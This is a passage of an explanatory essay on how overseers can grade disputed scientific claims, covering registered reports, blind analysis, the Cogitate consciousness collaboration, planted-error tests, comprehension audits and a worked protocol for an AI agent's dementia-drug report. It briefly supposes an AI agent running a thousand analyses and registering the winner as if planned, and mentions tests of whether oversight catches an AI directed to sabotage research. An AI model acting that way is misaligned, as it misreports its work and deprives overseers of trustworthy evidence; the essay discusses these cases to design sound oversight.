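Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that talk of "verifying" such claims is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants evaluators to investigate specific hypotheses and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that other scientists don't have to rely on the evaluators' judgement. Publication would let those scientists find out which of their disagreements are about the data, though it wouldn't give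 them a common standard.

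## How can a disputed claim be made gradable?

Experts who reject each other's standards of confirmation can sometimes still agree on which test to run, what each result would mean, and what anyone may do with the claim in the meantime. This is easiest before there is a result, because neither side knows yet who will benefit from the rules.

### Registered reports

A journal normally reviews a paper after the authors have their results. For a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the methods before anyone collects data, and the journal then commits to publishing the paper whatever the results. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, authors can later make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted it.

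*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes a comparison of 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles. In the registered reports, 56 per cent of the main outcomes were negative, compared with 4 per cent in the ordinary articles. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

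Filing a plan in advance seems to do less on its own than a registered report does. *Preregistration in practice* compared preregistered psychology studies with similar studies that had no registered plan, and found that the preregistered ones had neither a smaller share of positive results nor smaller effects. One possible reason, which *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* suggests, is that reviewers of a registered report see both the plan and the finished paper, so they can spot departures more easily.

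The format has also been tried in parapsychology, a field with a lot of disagreement. *Registered reports* compares 25 registered and 35 ordinary papers on extrasensory perception and psychokinesis. In the ordinary papers, 28.4 per cent of the statistical tests were significant. In the registered ones, 11 of 131 were, or 8.4 per cent. If psychic powers don't exist and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, about 6.5 of the 131 should be significant, and 11 is statistically consistent with that. A believer could still argue that the experiments weren't sensitive enough to detect a weak power. Registration rules out selective reporting as an explanation, but it doesn't make an invalid test valid, and an error that all the reviewers make can become part of the registered plan.

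An AI agent with access to 200,000 health records could run a thousand analyses in an afternoon, then register the one that worked as if it had been planned in advance. A registered plan for analyzing existing data therefore offers little assurance unless someone else withholds the data until the agent has filed the plan.

### Blind analysis

In a blind analysis, the analysts work on real data but can't see the answer until they have fixed their methods. Physicists at Fermilab did this when they measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. Their result depended on the frequency of a clock, and two people outside the team kept the exact frequency secret until the team had finished its analysis. When the team announced the result in 2021, few physicists questioned the measurement. But two ways of calculating the standard theory's prediction gave different values, so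 physicists still disagreed about whether the result was evidence of new physics.

For the dementia claim, a data custodian could shuffle the diagnoses among patients and give the agent the shuffled copy. The agent would write and debug its whole program on that copy, and the custodian would then run the program once on the real records. The immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues is a reason to expect this to help. Agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same results in the first round, and their results diverged only after they had seen some of them.

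However, blinding hides only the result in this dataset. An agent that has read hundreds of papers on immigration may already know which answer each measure tends to give, and could choose a measure on that basis.

### Two theories of consciousness

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration" for a study that people with opposing views design together. Consciousness research needed such studies. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed more than 400 experiments and found that an experiment's design alone was largely enough to predict which theory it would support.

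In March 2018, supporters of two leading theories of consciousness met with other researchers in Seattle to plan a joint test, and the project became the Cogitate Consortium. Global neuronal workspace theory, developed chiefly by Stanislas Dehaene, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, equates consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain.

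The theorists helped write the predictions, the criteria for passing and failing, and the interpretation of each outcome. Teams with no stake in either theory then collected and analysed the data. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), four months before the consortium announced any results.

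*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 256 participants. They looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, while watching for a few targets. Some were in a brain scanner, some had their brains' magnetic fields recorded, and 34 epilepsy patients had electrodes inside their skulls. For the scanner and magnetic recordings, the researchers tuned their methods on a third of the data and tested the predictions on the rest.

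| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what the person sees? | Predicted the front. Activity there revealed the kind of image, but hardly ever which way it faced. | Predicted mainly the back. Activity there revealed both. |
| How long does the activity last? | Predicted a burst at the front when an image appears and another when it vanishes. Only the first burst occurred. | Predicted activity at the back for as long as the image stays. This occurred, but not for the image's orientation. |
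| Which areas synchronise? | Predicted a brief link between front and back. The agreed measure did not support this, but an exploratory one did. | Predicted a lasting link within the back. Any link was brief. |

The missing second burst was the most serious failure for workspace theory. None of the 655 frontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern of two bursts. The same analysis found the pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, and many frontal electrodes responded when an image appeared. These checks show that the method could have detected the pattern.

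Integrated information theory failed most clearly on the lasting link, but this test was weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where one end of the link should have been, compared with 472 at the front of the brain.

### The quarrel over the failures

Kahneman had warned the project's leaders that adversaries don't change their minds. When they face an unwelcome result, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points." Melanie Boly, a supporter of integrated information theory, said at the announcement that the results corroborated the theory's overall claim and that the missing link might be due to "sampling limitations". Dehaene told Quanta Magazine that participants' minds had probably wandered, so their consciousness was no longer tied to the image when it vanished.

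Boly and Dehaene both blame another assumption, as Duhem's argument allows, but Boly's explanation has better support. There were few electrodes in early visual areas, and adding more there would test it. Dehaene's explanation needs separate evidence of when attention drifted. Researchers could ask participants to report when an image disappears, but then the brain activity might reflect the act of reporting, which the experiment was meant to avoid.

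Dehaene's side also has a better objection. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* argues that the results confirmed several key predictions, but that the study could not test the most central ones because every image was clearly visible. Those predictions concern the difference between consciously seeing something and unconsciously processing it. Dehaene didn't invent this objection after seeing the results, since he had preferred another of the consortium's experiments, in which people playing a video game sometimes miss the images. But he had agreed beforehand on what a failure in this experiment would mean.

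Other researchers doubted that the experiment tested the theories. In *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that the core claims of integrated information theory are untestable even in principle, and that the predictions tested so far don't distinguish it well from its rivals. Their article grew out of an open letter that called the theory pseudoscience and, according to The New York Times (2025), had 124 signatories. One signatory, Hakwan Lau, has his own theory and had reviewed the Cogitate paper negatively for *Nature*. Ferrante and colleagues concede part of the criticism. They tested where each theory locates consciousness in the brain, and a theorist could change the location and keep the mathematics.

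The consortium gave no verdict. It had ranked the predictions by importance in advance but had no formula for combining them, so it invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who was not involved, said in Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* that such a study is more likely to change minds in the wider community than among the theories' supporters. So far there is little sign that even the wider community has shifted. Lau said the challenges did not seem to have "done anything to the theories."

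Still, everyone can now see which agreed predictions failed. An overseer could also ask each side to list, before the test, the excuses it would accept for a failure and how to check them. Dehaene would then have had to mention mind-wandering before the experiment, when the designers could still have measured attention. The process took seven years from the first meeting to the paper in *Nature*, according to the consortium's history on ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. An overseer could therefore use this method only for claims that matter a great deal.

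### Tests with known answers

When the answer to a question is disputed, an overseer can first test the agent, or its reviewers, on questions whose answers are known. For example, the overseer could add an artificial effect to real records and see whether the agent finds it, or swap two column labels in a finished analysis and see whether a reviewer notices. LIGO's leaders did something similar when they secretly moved the detectors' mirrors. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to test whether a company's normal oversight catches an AI system that has been directed to sabotage research.

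Planted errors give a measurable miss rate, but it takes many of them to show that the rate is low. If a reviewer misses a share m of errors, the chance of catching all of n planted ones is

(1 − m)ⁿ

A reviewer who catches 60 out of 60 planted errors could still be missing nearly 5 per cent of such errors, because a reviewer with a 5 per cent miss rate would catch all 60 about 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and few people would have thought to plant the test file called "scheming_test.py".

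Another way is to use research that was finished after the model's training data ends. The overseer gives the agent the question and the data that were available beforehand, then compares its conclusion with the published result. The agent must not have internet access, and even then its training data may include the answer from a conference abstract or a draft. The overseer also needs new questions for each new model.

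The hardest problem is knowing whether success on known cases carries over to the disputed one. In 2023 Shirley Wang and colleagues used insurance records to imitate 32 randomised drug trials, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the trials' results. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely but only 0.53 for the other 16, so results from the first group would have been a poor guide to the second.

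Disputed claims are more likely to resemble the difficult half, since a claim often stays in dispute because nobody can run a clean trial. Suppose an agent is right 90 per cent of the time on questions with known answers, and would do no better than a coin toss on questions of a really different kind. If q is the probability that the disputed question is like the test questions, the agent's chance of being right is

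0.90q + 0.50(1 − q)

If q is 0.5, that is 0.70. Experts who disagree about the method will probably also disagree about q. Bowkis and colleagues see the same difficulty in training agents on easy tasks and then relying on them for hard ones.

### Inspecting how the work was done

An overseer can ask for a full record of an agent's work, including its code, its logs and the analyses it discarded. This addresses selective reporting, which reviewers of the final reports missed in the immigration experiment. It is also the only way to check that a plan came before the results. But logs show what an agent ran more reliably than they show why it ran it. They can also run to thousands of pages, and an overseer who uses another model to read them may repeat that model's mistakes.

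The people in charge of the agents may not understand the work either. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were not much faster on average. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, reviewers were making 36 per cent as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes by June 2026 as in early 2024.

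They propose comprehension audits, which test the people instead of the product. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, studies it, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people must explain how the work was designed, what the code does, why they made the main decisions, and what they found. They may use AI to find their way around the files but not to answer. No one person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer each important question. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in general can't.

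The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the shortfall, and after repeated failures it could have to withdraw earlier releases. The formula used for the number of palladium cathodes also gives the number of random audits needed. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. If only 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

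No company has tried this yet, and it could go wrong in obvious ways. Staff could cram, auditors who depend on the company for work could be lenient, and companies racing each other could weaken the rules. Bodkin and colleagues propose short notice, outside oversight of the auditors and a ban on punishing individuals. These safeguards are plausible but untested.

Both epidemiologists understand the dementia study and would pass the audit, so it can't settle their dispute. An audit can reveal that nobody knows why the agent excluded 9,000 patients, but not whether adjusted health records are good enough evidence.

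### Waiting for an outcome

Sometimes it is best to wait before grading a claim. In deferred grading, both sides name a future outcome that they would accept as settling the claim, and the overseer limits what anyone may do based on the claim until then. For the dementia claim, the outcome could be the result of a randomised trial. Until that result is known, a funding agency could pay for research on the drug, but doctors would not prescribe it to prevent dementia.

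The agreement has to be specific. Observational studies once suggested that hormone treatment after the menopause protected women from heart disease. In 2002 a large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found slightly more heart disease among women who took combined hormones. Some defenders replied that the participants, whose average age was 63, had started treatment too late to benefit. That hypothesis was reasonable, and researchers could test it on younger women, but the trial had not ended the argument. Both sides would have done better to state beforehand which women the trial had to include.

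Waiting also has a cost. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, b the yearly benefit of acting on it if it is true, h the yearly harm if it is false, and T the number of years until the outcome. Compared with waiting, acting now is worth

p × b × T − (1 − p) × h × T

With p at 0.63, the average of the two epidemiologists' probabilities, acting now is better if b is more than about 0.59 times h. This assumes that the harm stops when the trial's results come out and doctors change course.

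If the harm is irreversible, the second term becomes (1 − p) × L, where L is the whole loss. Suppose L is 1,000 times the benefit of acting early. Even at p = 0.99, the result is 0.99 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −9 in units of that benefit. Overseers should refuse to act if they know that the claim is in doubt. But in some cases only the result of acting would convince both sides, and if the grade was wrong, the harm would already be done.

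The safety of an advanced AI system may be such a case. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish two ways in which automated alignment research could fail: researchers may know that they have found no way to align the next system, in which case they can hold it back, or they may mistakenly conclude that it is safe and see no reason to wait. A company could make some mistakes reversible by releasing a system in stages, with limited powers at first. Experts may still disagree about how well good behaviour under restrictions predicts behaviour without them.

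### A protocol for the dementia claim

The procedures work better together because each addresses a different weakness. In the example below, an overseer applies them to the AI agent's dementia report. The results are invented, but an overseer could take these steps today.

1. Fix the claim. The panel rewrites it as: "Among people aged 60 to 75 who need treatment for high blood pressure, starting with this drug instead of the usual alternative lowers the risk of a dementia diagnosis within five years." *Human choice: whether a recorded diagnosis is a good enough measure of dementia.*
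2. Name the standards. Each epidemiologist writes down what would persuade her or him, and applies the same rule to an older result that she or he dislikes. They end up with three standards: adjustment for recorded differences between patients, a further correction for unrecorded ones, and random assignment. *Human choice: which standards are reasonable enough to list.*
3. Agree what the results will mean. The claim passes a standard if the 95% interval excludes "no effect". Both sides also list the excuses they would accept for a failure. *Human choice: the threshold, and which excuses to allow.*
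4. Hide the answer. A custodian obtains 150,000 records from a health system whose data the agent has never seen, and gives the agent a copy with the diagnoses shuffled. *Human choice: whether these patients are similar enough to those in the claim.*
5. Run tests with known answers. The custodian plants effects of several sizes and removes a column, such as income, to see how far the estimates shift. The panel also picks an outcome that the drug shouldn't affect, here household burns. If people on the drug have fewer burns, they probably differ from other patients in some unrecorded way, such as being more careful. *Human choice: the pass mark, and whether burns are a fair test of the differences that matter for dementia.*
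6. Run the analysis. The custodian runs one main analysis, which the panel has chosen in advance, and a multiverse analysis of the other options it considers valid. *Human choice: which options are valid.*
7. Inspect the work. An auditor reads the logs and questions the people responsible for the agent. *Human choice: how much they need to understand.*
8. Grade the claim and limit its use. *Human choice: which standard each action requires.*

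Suppose that people on the drug turn out to have 0.91 times the dementia risk of similar patients on the alternative, with an interval from 0.85 to 0.97. But they also have 0.95 times the risk of burns, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.00. If the unrecorded differences affect burns and dementia equally, the corrected figure is

0.91 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.96

Treating the two estimates as independent, its interval runs from about 0.88 to 1.04. The overseer can now issue conditional grades:

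| Standard | Change in dementia risk | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment for recorded differences | 9 per cent lower (3 to 15 per cent lower) | Confirmed |
| Further correction for unrecorded differences | 4 per cent lower (12 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher) | Inconclusive |
| Random assignment | No trial yet | Untested |

The epidemiologist who accepted the original report may object that carelessness causes burns but not dementia, so the correction is too large. The other epidemiologist may reply that the correction is too small. More health records could narrow the intervals, but they won't settle this disagreement.

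The panel decided in step 8 that funding a trial requires only the first standard, while recommending the drug to prevent dementia requires random assignment. The overseer therefore approves a trial but makes no change to prescriptions. Before the trial starts, both epidemiologists agree on how long it must run and on blood tests to show who took the pills, so that neither can wait until after seeing the result to object that the trial was too short or that participants didn't take the drug.
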